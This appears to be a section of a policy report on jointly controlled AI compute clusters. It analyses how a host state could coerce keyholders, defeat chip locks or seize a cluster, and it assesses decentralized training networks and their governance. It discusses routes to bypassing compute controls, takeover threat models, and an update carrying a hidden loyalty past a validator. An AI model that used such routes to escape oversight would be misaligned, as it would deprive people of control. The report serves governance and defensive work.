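A firm that obeys the law has to accept the keyholders' refusal, but a government can threaten the keyholders, give orders to the chipmaker or send police into the data centre. No jointly controlled cluster exists, so nobody has tested one against a government. The evidence consists of what designers expect their own safeguards to withstand and cases in which governments pressured technology companies for other reasons.

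### Four forms of coercion

Any five of the nine keyholders can approve work on the 100,000-chip cluster, so a government that wants to run it alone could order keyholders to sign. This takes no engineering, and the chips would accept a forced signature just as they would a free one. But the government needs five keyholders within its reach, which can include keyholders abroad who have relatives, property or customers in the country.

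A government could bypass all nine keyholders by ordering the chipmaker to sign new firmware. This would work only if the chips accept updates signed by the chipmaker alone, as today's do, and if the chipmaker has to obey that government.

A government that seizes the site gets the chips but not the signatures needed to renew their licences. The chips keep working until those licences expire, and then the government has to defeat the locks to keep using them.

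The government could also use chips without locks. If only this cluster has locks, the government could take over another company's cluster. If all new chips have locks, it would need older chips or its own factories. Aarne and Petrie expect that a state able to make chips could gradually leave an agreement this way, which would give other countries time to react. They add that no state yet has a complete domestic supply chain for the most advanced chips.

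### From an executive to a superpower

A lone executive is the weakest adversary because he can give orders to his staff but not to outside keyholders. A secret private project with about $1 billion, which Petrie treats as his main adversary, could hire hardware experts but would have to hide from the police. A host state that imports its chips has its own police and laboratories and doesn't need to hide.

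The most dangerous adversary is a host state that also has the chipmaker on its territory. Petrie warns that such a state may have helped design or manufacture the chips and may know secret weaknesses in the cryptography. The United States, where Nvidia is based, comes closest to this, although it still needs foreign equipment to make new chips.

Aarne and Petrie regard the participating states as the main attackers. They want to publish the procedures for overseeing chip production so that outsiders can look for flaws, since those states would know the procedures anyway.

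### What governments have done to companies

In February 2016, a US magistrate judge ordered Apple to write software that would let the FBI guess the passcode of a dead attacker's iPhone without the phone erasing its data. The FBI needed Apple because iPhones accept only software that Apple has signed. Apple refused, and told the court that the work would take six to ten people two to four weeks. The government dropped the case in late March, after an outside party found a way into the phone. No higher court ruled on whether the government could force Apple to sign.

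Ten years later, the US Defense Department demanded that Anthropic drop its bans on using its models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. Copp and Duncan, in *Hegseth threatens to force AI firm to share tech, escalating Anthropic standoff*, quote an official who said the department would otherwise use the Defense Production Act to compel the company "regardless of if they want to or not". This 1950 law lets the president make companies prioritise national defence orders. A lawyer in AP's *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (2026) said no government had ever used it to make a company produce something the company considered unsafe.

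Anthropic still refused. In March 2026 the department instead blacklisted it as a risk to the military's supply chain, which Anthropic says has cost it billions of dollars in business. The department had issued two designations. A federal judge in California struck one down in August for violating Anthropic's right to free speech, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

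The majority in Washington took seriously the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models might shut down and cause military operations to fail. A government could make the same argument, with more justification, about a cluster that foreign keyholders can switch off. The ruling may not last. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018. The government asked the court in November not to rehear it (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

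Anthropic held to its refusal, but the Pentagon could still get AI from other companies. The Decoder's *Anthropic refuses Pentagon demand to loosen military AI restrictions* reports that the Pentagon was already negotiating with Google, xAI and OpenAI in February. *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (Constantin, 2026) reports that 90% of the Pentagon's classified AI work had moved away from Anthropic by September. A refusal by keyholders would have just as little effect on a government that could get unlocked chips elsewhere.

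Keyholders may also be easier to force than a developer, because signing takes only a moment and no skill. Mondaq's *The Compulsion Paradox And The Pentagon-Anthropic Spat* explains that developers train safety restrictions into the model itself, so removing them produces a different system with unpredictable behaviour. The government would have needed Anthropic's engineers to remove them.

Governments can make a company stop much faster. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the company disabled two models because of an export-control order that arrived at 5:21 pm on 12 June and gave no details of the security concern. The Geek's *Claude Fable 5 возвращается*, a Russian news item, says the company had 90 minutes to comply. The government lifted the order before 1 July. Citing Politico, The Geek reports that Anthropic had first agreed to cooperate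 with the government on releasing new models. A host state can therefore usually veto a run whether or not it has a key, so joint control has to prevent the state from starting one alone.

The Dutch government went further with Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in Nijmegen. In September 2025 it used a 1952 law to give itself power over the company's decisions. This was easy to do, but Nexperia still depended on a plant in China to package most of its chips. Within days, China blocked exports from that plant, and carmakers began to run short of chips. The Dutch government suspended its order on 19 November, about seven weeks after issuing it.

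### The sceptical argument

A sceptic can argue that none of the designs for joint control would restrain a determined host state. The argument has four premises:

1. A host state can take the hardware.
2. It can remove or bypass the controls.
3. It can do so before others respond.
4. What it gains outlasts their response.

A host state could almost certainly seize the hardware, but it might struggle to run it. Faults would interrupt the cluster's work many times a day, and the people who know how to fix them might refuse to help. But a large state could probably find replacement staff at other companies. Placing some of the chips abroad is a better safeguard, though it protects only those chips.

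Whether a state can remove or bypass the controls is less certain. Aarne and Petrie concede that, at least at first, nobody could consider the enclosures perfectly tamper-proof against someone with unrestricted access. Researchers have also broken the security of server processors with cheap equipment. But defeating one lock in a laboratory is very different from defeating the locks on 100,000 chips without ruining them. Nobody has made an AI chip with embedded locks or a self-destructing enclosure, so there is no evidence about how long a state would need to defeat them.

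The number of chips matters less if the state wants a finished model. Aarne and Petrie note that extracting a powerful model may require compromising only one device, while breaking the rules on training requires compromising many. It seems safest to assume that a state will eventually defeat any control on its own territory, and that it will get the weights first.

Nobody knows whether a state that seized the compute would keep its lead once others responded. Aarne and Petrie worry that a lead in AI could speed up further AI research until rivals can't catch up. MacAskill and Hadshar think that the first project to reach superintelligence could dominate the world unless others checked it quickly, but say it is unknown how fast or how concentrated such progress would be. Other countries might be able to force the leader to share its model weights by threatening war or withholding parts for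 chipmaking. A single cluster with half a percent of the world's compute would be unlikely to give its owner a lasting lead unless everyone else had agreed to stop.

### Time to unlock and time to gain

The remaining premise is about speed. After its partners notice, the state still has to unlock the chips and run them long enough to gain something its partners can't undo. It succeeds if this takes less time than its partners need to respond effectively.

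For example, suppose the partners need 60 days to agree on a threat serious enough to make the state give up, and the state needs one training run of 10²⁶ operations, which takes 29 days. Without locks, the state finishes the run 31 days before the partners agree. If it first needs 40 days to unlock the chips, it would finish nine days after they agree, which is too late. The locks therefore have to hold for more than the 31 days by which the partners would otherwise be late.

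The state could start the run before it had unlocked every chip. If it unlocked 1,000 chips a day and added them to the run, it would finish after about 76 days. At 10,000 a day, it would finish after 34 days, only five days later than with no locks. Most of the delay would therefore have to come from the time the state needs to find a reliable unlocking method. It could do that work in secret on a few chips before it seized the cluster, and its partners wouldn't know it had begun.

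Few of the relevant times are known.

| Step | Time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Making a company switch off a model | 90 minutes | One press report of the order of June 2026 |
| Writing software that skips a security check | Two to four weeks | Apple's estimate for a phone in 2016 |
| Waiting for licences to run out | Days to a week | A choice by the designers |
| Defeating the locks on 100,000 chips | Unknown | No tests |
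| Copying a terabyte of weights | 17 minutes | Calculation, at one gigabyte a second |
| Training with 10²⁶ operations | 29 days | Calculation, with all 100,000 chips |
| Turning a lead in AI into a decisive advantage | Unknown | Guesses |

Petrie's estimate of a year to guess a licence covers only one kind of attack, and a state would look for an easier one.

The value of a delay depends on how fast AI is improving. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given result threefold each year, a month's lead is worth about 10% more compute. Forethought also describes a scenario in which efficiency rises 100,000-fold within a year, which would make a month's lead worth 2.6 times as much compute and two months' lead nearly seven times. Locks that held for six weeks would be only a nuisance at the slower rate, but at the faster rate they could decide who came out ahead. The partners would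 also have much less time to respond if progress were that fast.

If partners can check compliance almost in real time, a state would have to complete its decisive move within hours to escape their response. Aarne and Petrie wrote in 2025 that such a fast move didn't seem particularly plausible. Their assessment is reassuring only if the partners can also act within hours, which governments rarely do.

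### Which defences would add time

Having keyholders abroad is the cheapest defence, provided that fewer than five of the nine are within the host state's reach. The keys have to be abroad too, because a foreign keyholder can't stop the US government from taking a smart card kept in a safe in Virginia.

Expiring licences don't make the chips take longer to unlock. But if a state seizes the chips, they stop when the licence runs out unless the keyholders renew it, so the partners don't have to agree on a response first. A well-prepared state will strike just after a renewal, so a one-week licence gives it a week of computing, and any licences the operator has saved give it more.

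Some hardware destroys its keys or circuits when someone opens it, so a state that made mistakes while breaking in would lose chips. If it ruined half of them, the training run would take twice as long. But this defence doesn't stop the state from ordering the chipmaker to provide new firmware, which can be installed without opening the hardware.

The Nexperia case suggests that dependence on foreign supplies can force a government to back down within weeks. That pressure may be weaker against a state that seizes an AI cluster, because the cluster already has its chips, whereas carmakers need new ones every week. Aarne and Petrie suggest that countries could spread out chip production so that no state or bloc could make advanced chips alone. This would also make it harder for a state to build its own chips without locks.

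Partners could also retaliate more directly against a member that broke away. Forethought lists trade bans, cyber attacks, strikes on data centres and even war among the threats that countries might use to stop the United States from developing AGI alone, and partners could make the same threats. A threat of war against a nuclear-armed state isn't very credible today, but governments that expected to lose all their power might take much greater risks.

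Aarne and Petrie call mutual vetoes over chips a less explosive version of "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM), a 2025 proposal in which great powers deter each other by threatening to sabotage AI projects. A state using its veto would refuse a licence, which is far milder than bombing a data centre.

Their report also contains a simple model of when a state would break an agreement. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to the state, winning an AI race is worth *w*, and losing is worth nothing. With probability *d*, a race ends in catastrophe for everyone. If it doesn't, the state that breaks away first wins with probability *p*. Breaking away is therefore worth *w*(1 − *d*)*p*. Aarne and Petrie set *w* at 1.5 and *d* at 10%, which makes breaking away worth 1.35*p*. The state then gains by breaking away only if its chance of winning is above 74%.

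These numbers are assumptions, and the conclusion depends heavily on *w*. If winning is worth three times as much as keeping the agreement, a 37% chance of winning is enough. A leader who wants to rule the world might value winning far more than that. Locks and retaliation can still help by reducing *p*, but they would have to reduce it a lot.

Aarne and Petrie also argue that locks could make breaking away more tempting. Under an agreement that relies only on verification, the other states can start racing as soon as one breaks the rules. If every chip has a lock, a state that has secretly learned to defeat the locks can use its own chips without limits while its rivals' chips stay restricted. If changing the rules also required that state's signature, it could keep those restrictions in place by refusing to sign. They think this danger could make such agreements unacceptable to major states.

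Choosing the right number of required signatures can reduce this danger. If the state that breaks away has *h* of the nine keys, the rule should require more than *h* signatures, so that the state can't approve its own work, but no more than 9 − *h*, so that the others can approve theirs. If the state has one key, any number from two to eight works. If it has four, only five works, and if it has five, no number works. The same limits should apply to firmware updates, which rules out requiring every major state to sign them.

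### Why breakable controls may still help

Even controls that a state can break would make a takeover easier to detect. Today a government could redirect a frontier cluster to its own purposes through a secret contract, and other countries might not find out for months. Under joint control, it would have to stop asking for licences, and if the data centre's electricity use didn't fall, the partners would have good reason to suspect that the chips were running without approval.

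A government might instead claim that some of its chips had gone missing and use them in a hidden data centre. Aarne and Petrie note that the licensing authorities could refuse licences for the missing chips, so the loss would do no harm as long as the locks held. They also suggest thoroughly testing one in a thousand new chips. If a government had secretly arranged for 1,000 chips to leave the factory with faulty locks, the tests would have a 63% chance of finding at least one. If there were 100,000 such chips, they would almost certainly find one. If there were only one, the chance would be 0.1%, so testing protects control over large training runs much better than it protects the weights.

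A takeover would also need many people's cooperation. If unlocking each chip took an hour of skilled work, which is a guess, unlocking 100,000 chips in a month would take nearly 600 people. Some might refuse, and a would-be dictator would need their cooperation before he could use the cluster's AI to replace them. This protection is weaker if he already controls other clusters. It is weaker still if the chips accept firmware with only the manufacturer's approval, because he might then need only the six to ten people that Apple mentioned.

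The extra weeks are a good reason to build joint control, as long as nobody relies on it to stop a superpower indefinitely. It would be most useful to partners who had agreed in advance how to use that time.

The ratings in the table are judgements, not test results. They assume that the locks work as designed, all large clusters have them, and most keyholders and their keys are outside the host state. "Holds" means the adversary probably couldn't run a frontier-scale workload alone, and "slows" means it probably could after a delay.

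| Design | Lone executive | Secret $1 billion project | Host state that imports its chips | Host state with the chipmaker on its territory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Votes in a jointly owned company | Slows | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Licence check in firmware that the chipmaker signs alone | Holds | Slows | Slows | Fails |
| Thousands of locks on each chip | Holds | Holds | Slows | Slows, unless the chipmaker built in a bypass |
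| Supervising processor with jointly signed updates and a self-destructing enclosure | Holds | Holds | Slows | Slows, until it makes chips without one |
| Split key for the weights, without chip locks | Holds for that model, but not for new training | Holds if it steals only the encrypted file | Fails once the model is running | Fails once the model is running |
| Sites in several countries with joint inspectors, without chip locks | Slows | Slows, if inspectors notice missing chips | Fails at its own sites | Fails at its own sites |
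| Chip locks, split key and sites in several countries | Holds | Holds | Slows, and leaves the partners with working chips | Slows, and leaves the partners with working chips |

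## Decentralized networks as another form of shared control

A government can seize a large data centre partly because all the chips are in one place. Some developers instead train AI models over the internet on machines that belong to many people. Several of these networks pay the owners in tokens, units of a cryptocurrency that people can trade and sometimes vote with. Supporters say this keeps AI from belonging to any one company or state. But a network counts as joint control only if its participants can prevent a run by refusing to take part.

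### One round of training

In 2026 the company Covenant AI finished a model that it had trained through Bittensor, a blockchain that pays for AI work in a token called TAO. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports that each participant needed at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips and had a complete copy of the model.

Each participant starts a round with an assigned share of the training text. It trains its copy of the model for 30 steps, which takes about 20 minutes, and then calculates how much each weight has changed.

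Sending all 72 billion changes at 32 bits each would take 288 gigabytes. The software therefore divides them into blocks of 4,096 and sends only the 64 largest changes in each block. Each of these takes 2 bits for its approximate value and 12 for its position, so a block shrinks from 131,072 bits to 896, a factor of about 146. The participant saves what it left out and adds 95% of it to the next round's changes, so a small change that keeps recurring eventually becomes large enough to send.

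A program called a validator then checks the updates by measuring how well the model predicts a small sample of text before and after applying a participant's update. If the update improves predictions more on other text than on the text the participant was assigned, the participant gets a negative score, because it may have copied someone else's work. To save time, the validator tests only some participants in each round and keeps a running ranking of all of them.

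The validator picks up to 20 updates and scales them so that an unusually large one can't dominate. Everyone downloads these updates, averages them and applies the result, which makes all the copies identical again. The exchange takes about 70 seconds, so the chips spend 94.5% of their time computing.

Projects on Bittensor reward participants for useful work, but their payment rules differ. *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (2025) describes a project that pays tokens in proportion to each machine's measured work. An earlier scheme paid only the winner, which encouraged participants not to share their models.

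These checks protect the training run from lazy or dishonest participants. But the validator cannot determine whether the model should be trained at all, which keyholders would have to decide. It would probably also accept an update that improved the model's predictions while adding a hidden loyalty.

### The largest runs

The table compares four large runs. The figures for the first two come from Lidin and colleagues and from Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). The operation counts for Consilience and Covenant-72B assume six operations per parameter for each token of text, a common rule of thumb.

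| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Operations | Who could take part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (Prime Intellect) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | Approved participants, up to 14 at a time |
| Consilience, first run (Nous Research) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | Approved participants |
| Covenant-72B (Covenant AI) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | Anyone with the hardware, up to 20 per round |
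| Pluralis-8B (Pluralis Research) | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 3.1 × 10²² | Owners of suitable chips, about 60 at a time |

Lidin and colleagues count at least 70 participants over Covenant-72B's whole training run. They call this a minimum because they counted account numbers, which can pass from one participant to another. But one participant could also have registered several accounts, which would make the count too high. The finished model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a widely used knowledge test, compared with 65.6% for Meta's LLaMA-2-70B. That score is impressive for a model trained over ordinary internet connections, but LLaMA-2-70B dates from 2023.

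Pluralis-8B used much less powerful machines. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) report in *Agora* that 330 machines, most with consumer graphics cards, contributed over 40 days. The network got 63% as much training out of its chips as a conventional H100 cluster would.

Developers have also used networks for reinforcement learning, which requires the machines to exchange less data. Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2 by having more than 800 machines attempt problems, then using their combined attempts to improve an existing model with 32 billion parameters. However, it then trained the larger INTELLECT-3 in a conventional, centralized way.

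In December 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the largest decentralized runs had used about a thousandth as much compute as frontier models such as xAI's Grok 4. Covenant-72B is within the range that Epoch AI gave for those runs, so it didn't narrow the gap. The 100,000-chip cluster in the running example could do as many operations as Covenant-72B's training run in a little over three hours. Covenant AI's network was the fastest that Epoch AI found. At the speed Epoch AI measured, a run of 10²⁶ operations would take that network three and a half years, compared with 29 days on the cluster.

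Epoch AI calculates that decentralized training runs have grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier runs. If both trends continued, decentralized runs would catch up with frontier runs in about five and a half years. Epoch AI thinks the technology could work at frontier scale but that developers are unlikely to attract enough chips this decade.

Its comparisons with other networks give very different limits. At its peak speed, Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, could do about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, a fifth of the 10²⁶ threshold. A network with about $30 billion of equipment, as much as Bitcoin has, could train a model with 3 × 10²⁷ operations. So the limit depends mainly on whether people will pay participants as well as they pay Bitcoin miners.

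Larger networks also use compute less efficiently. With one common method, going from one group of chips to eight wastes about a third of the compute. Epoch AI roughly extrapolates that training across 10,000 groups would take six times as many operations as training in a single cluster.

### Starting alone and stopping alone

Under joint control, no one can start a frontier run alone. The builders of open networks have almost the opposite goal, which is to make a system that no one can stop.

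In Covenant-72B, an average of 24 participants submitted updates in each round and the validator used about 17. The organizers deliberately kept spare participants so they could quickly replace anyone who left. Around step 40,000 of the Pluralis run, many contributors left at once, and training recovered within a few thousand steps without anyone intervening. This is good engineering, but it leaves a participant who thinks a run is dangerous with little power to stop it. Three refusals are enough to stop the work under a 3-of-5 rule, while an open network stops only if nearly everyone who is willing to join refuses. Pluralis had plenty of replacements, since 612 would-be contributors applied (counted by internet address) and only 208 ever got in.

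The organizer can also start a training run without anyone else's consent. Pluralis ran the first 5,000 steps entirely on its own machines before it let the public join.

So far, the companies behind these networks can also stop them. Pluralis ran the only service that could admit machines, and it alone ran the first and last of the model's seven stages. If it had switched those off, the contributors would have had only pieces of a model. Avraham and colleagues acknowledge that the run "was not decentralized", though they want later versions to work without a central organizer.

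They also say that no single party ever has the full weights, because each machine holds just one stage. But Pluralis had machines at all seven stages, so it could have assembled the full model. It ran 44 machines alongside the roughly 60 that contributors had connected at any time. If its machines in the middle stages were as fast as those at the ends, it supplied more than half of the computing power. One company could therefore start the run, stop it and keep the result, even though outside contributors supplied much of the computing power.

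An open network also doesn't restrain the firm in the running example, whose 100,000 chips work without anyone else's approval. It may even help the firm. Covenant AI published its model's weights, which take up 72 gigabytes at one byte each and just fit on an H100, so the firm could run a copy on every chip it has.

So an open network adds an actor without restraining the existing ones. It could also weaken locks on other chips. Buterin's weekly signatures would not apply to consumer devices, and consumer cards did much of the computation for Pluralis-8B. For now this exemption looks harmless, because 10²⁶ operations would take more than 350 years at that run's speed. Covenant-72B would have been easier to stop, since its participants used data-centre chips of the kind that would need the signatures. Training across many small sites also makes compute thresholds harder to enforce.

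A network could adopt joint control if its builders wanted to. Pluralis gives each admitted machine a short-lived signed credential, and the other machines reject any machine without one. If three of five independent keyholders had to sign each credential, the keyholders could end a run by letting the credentials lapse, much as with operating licences. But participants control their own machines and Pluralis has published its code, so anyone who disliked the keyholders' decision could start a copy of the network with a different admission service. Without locks in the chips, the keyholders would control only the original network.

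### Who controls Bittensor

A decentralized network might have something like joint control if its token holders could vote to refuse a run. Bittensor is a useful test because it hosted Covenant-72B and is promoted as a network that no single party controls.

Bittensor's *Governance* says that, in practice, changes to the network's software and rules go through three keys belonging to the Opentensor Foundation, and that there is "no on-chain voting today". According to Bittensor's developer documentation, any two of the three keys are enough, and the foundation appointed the developers who hold them. This is formally a 2-of-3 rule, but if the foundation can direct or replace the holders, they count as a single keyholder.

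Covenant AI left Bittensor in April 2026, a month after publishing its results. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reports that Covenant AI's founder, Sam Dare, accused Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves of controlling the three keys and making changes "without process and without consensus". Dare also said Steeves had suspended the new tokens that paid Covenant AI's projects and had sold tokens to pressure the company. TAO lost 15% of its value within two hours of the announcement.

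Steeves denied most of this. In The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026), he said he can't suspend payments and has no privileges beyond those of other token holders. He had sold some of his tokens in Covenant AI's projects because, he said, the projects weren't running. He added that the sales were small and affected the projects' payments the same way anyone else's trades do. He didn't respond to the claim that he controls the three keys.

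The public evidence doesn't show who was right. But even on Steeves's account, a large investor can reduce a project's income by selling its tokens, without holding a vote or asking the other holders.

Bittensor plans to have groups of reviewers check proposals before they take effect. Its *Governance Plan*, last updated in August 2026, says that this system is not yet in operation and warns that the review stage will add no check on the three keyholders until the groups have members.

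Voting by token would let a rich company or government buy control that it would otherwise have to negotiate. In April 2022 an attacker borrowed about $1 billion in cryptocurrency to get a two-thirds majority in Beanstalk, a project whose token holders voted on proposals. The attacker approved a transfer of the project's funds and repaid the loan in the same transaction. Longer waiting periods can prevent this kind of attack, but they don't stop a buyer who is willing to wait.

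Low turnout makes control even cheaper. If the holders of only 10% of the tokens vote, anyone with just over 5% of all tokens can decide the result.

*Bittensor Protocol* (2025) measures how concentrated power is by counting the fewest wallets that could together take majority control of each project on the network. This resembles counting the keyholders an attacker needs under an m-of-n rule. But the number of people needed could be smaller, because one person can own many wallets.

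Courts can also reach these networks through the organizations that run them. Pluralis is a company, and Covenant-72B's participants exchanged their updates through storage rented from Cloudflare, an American firm. Courts may be able to act even against a group of token holders without a company. In 2023 a US federal court ordered Ooki DAO, whose token holders ran a trading platform, to pay about $640,000 and take down its website. A host state could use similar orders against an AI network, though they would work less well on participants abroad who had their own copies of the software and the model.

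### The case for spreading AI out

Supporters of open networks can accept much of this and still think concentrated control is worse. Avraham and colleagues object that only a few organizations can assemble a frontier cluster, while many chips elsewhere go unused for training. They want the people who contribute those chips to own the resulting model together and share its value.

Buterin adds in *d/acc* that the centre is often "itself the source of risk". His main example is Covid, where he says government-funded research may have caused the pandemic and the World Health Organization then took years to acknowledge that the virus was airborne. A small group of AI keyholders could make similar mistakes that affect everyone.

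A decentralized network can only counterbalance a dominant company if its models are comparable, and with a thousandth of the compute, they aren't. If the network did catch up, it would be much better at preventing a monopoly, but its participants would also have dangerous capabilities that no keyholder could switch off.

Buterin himself doesn't think decentralization is enough. He argues that where attack is easier than defence, spreading a technology may stop one feared group from taking over but leaves a constant risk of catastrophe. Someone could also offer everyone protection and then stay in power permanently. Decentralization also doesn't address the worry that AI systems could take power from humans in general.

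A simple calculation supports his point about catastrophe. Suppose each group with a dangerous model has a 1% chance a year of causing a disaster with it, independently of the others. The chance of at least one disaster in a year is just under 10% with ten groups and 95% with 300. Extra groups make it harder for any one to dominate, but they don't help against a weapon that a single group could use to cause a disaster.

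He would therefore prioritise technologies that make defence easier, such as air filtering, rapid vaccine production and secure software. If these worked well enough, each group's 1% would fall and more groups could safely have powerful AI. An open training network doesn't prioritise defence by itself, since it pays for any update that improves the model.

### Copying part of a network

Ben Goertzel, who founded the decentralized AI project SingularityNET, thinks an open network is probably safer than a powerful AI inside a company or government laboratory. But in *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 2*, he identifies a weak point in his argument, which is that somebody could copy part of a beneficial network and retrain it to replace its good goals with selfish ones. Covenant-72B had no protection against this, because every participant had the complete model throughout training.

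Goertzel's remedy is to make the whole network capable of things that no stealable part can do. He applies this to Hyperon, an AI system he and his colleagues are developing. One component of Hyperon uses what the system has learned in many fields to choose the next reasoning step. A copy that had learned to reason only about finance, for example, should be much less capable than the full network.

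A thief could still copy the component that makes the choices. Goertzel would divide it among many machines by secret sharing and run it through secure multi-party computation, so that no machine ever had a readable copy. The machines would reveal only the next step. Most of the reasoning would run as ordinary computation, which avoids much of the delay that makes multi-party computation impractical for whole language models. Pluralis's work on unextractable models has a similar aim but splits the model's layers instead.

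The riskiest tasks would also need approval from more machines, while simple tasks would need none. Goertzel gives the example of a task that draws on biology, chemistry, security and ethics, which might need a minimum number of trusted machines from each field, independent validators and a vote by the network's governing body. This design is much closer to joint control than existing networks are, because nobody could use the most dangerous abilities alone.

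It is still a design, and Goertzel says he has only begun to work out the mathematics. It also depends on separating a small, essential component from the rest of the system. Today's language models have no obvious component like this, so the shortcut probably wouldn't work for them.

Goertzel admits several other limits. Someone could collect the network's answers over a long time and train an imitation on them. He would make this harder by limiting and monitoring questions and by having the protected component change constantly. A group with enough machines to give approval could still use the network for something harmful, and an attacker might create such a group by registering many false identities. One carelessly saved log file could expose the whole component. The network would be easiest to copy early on, before it had learned enough to be much more capable than its parts.
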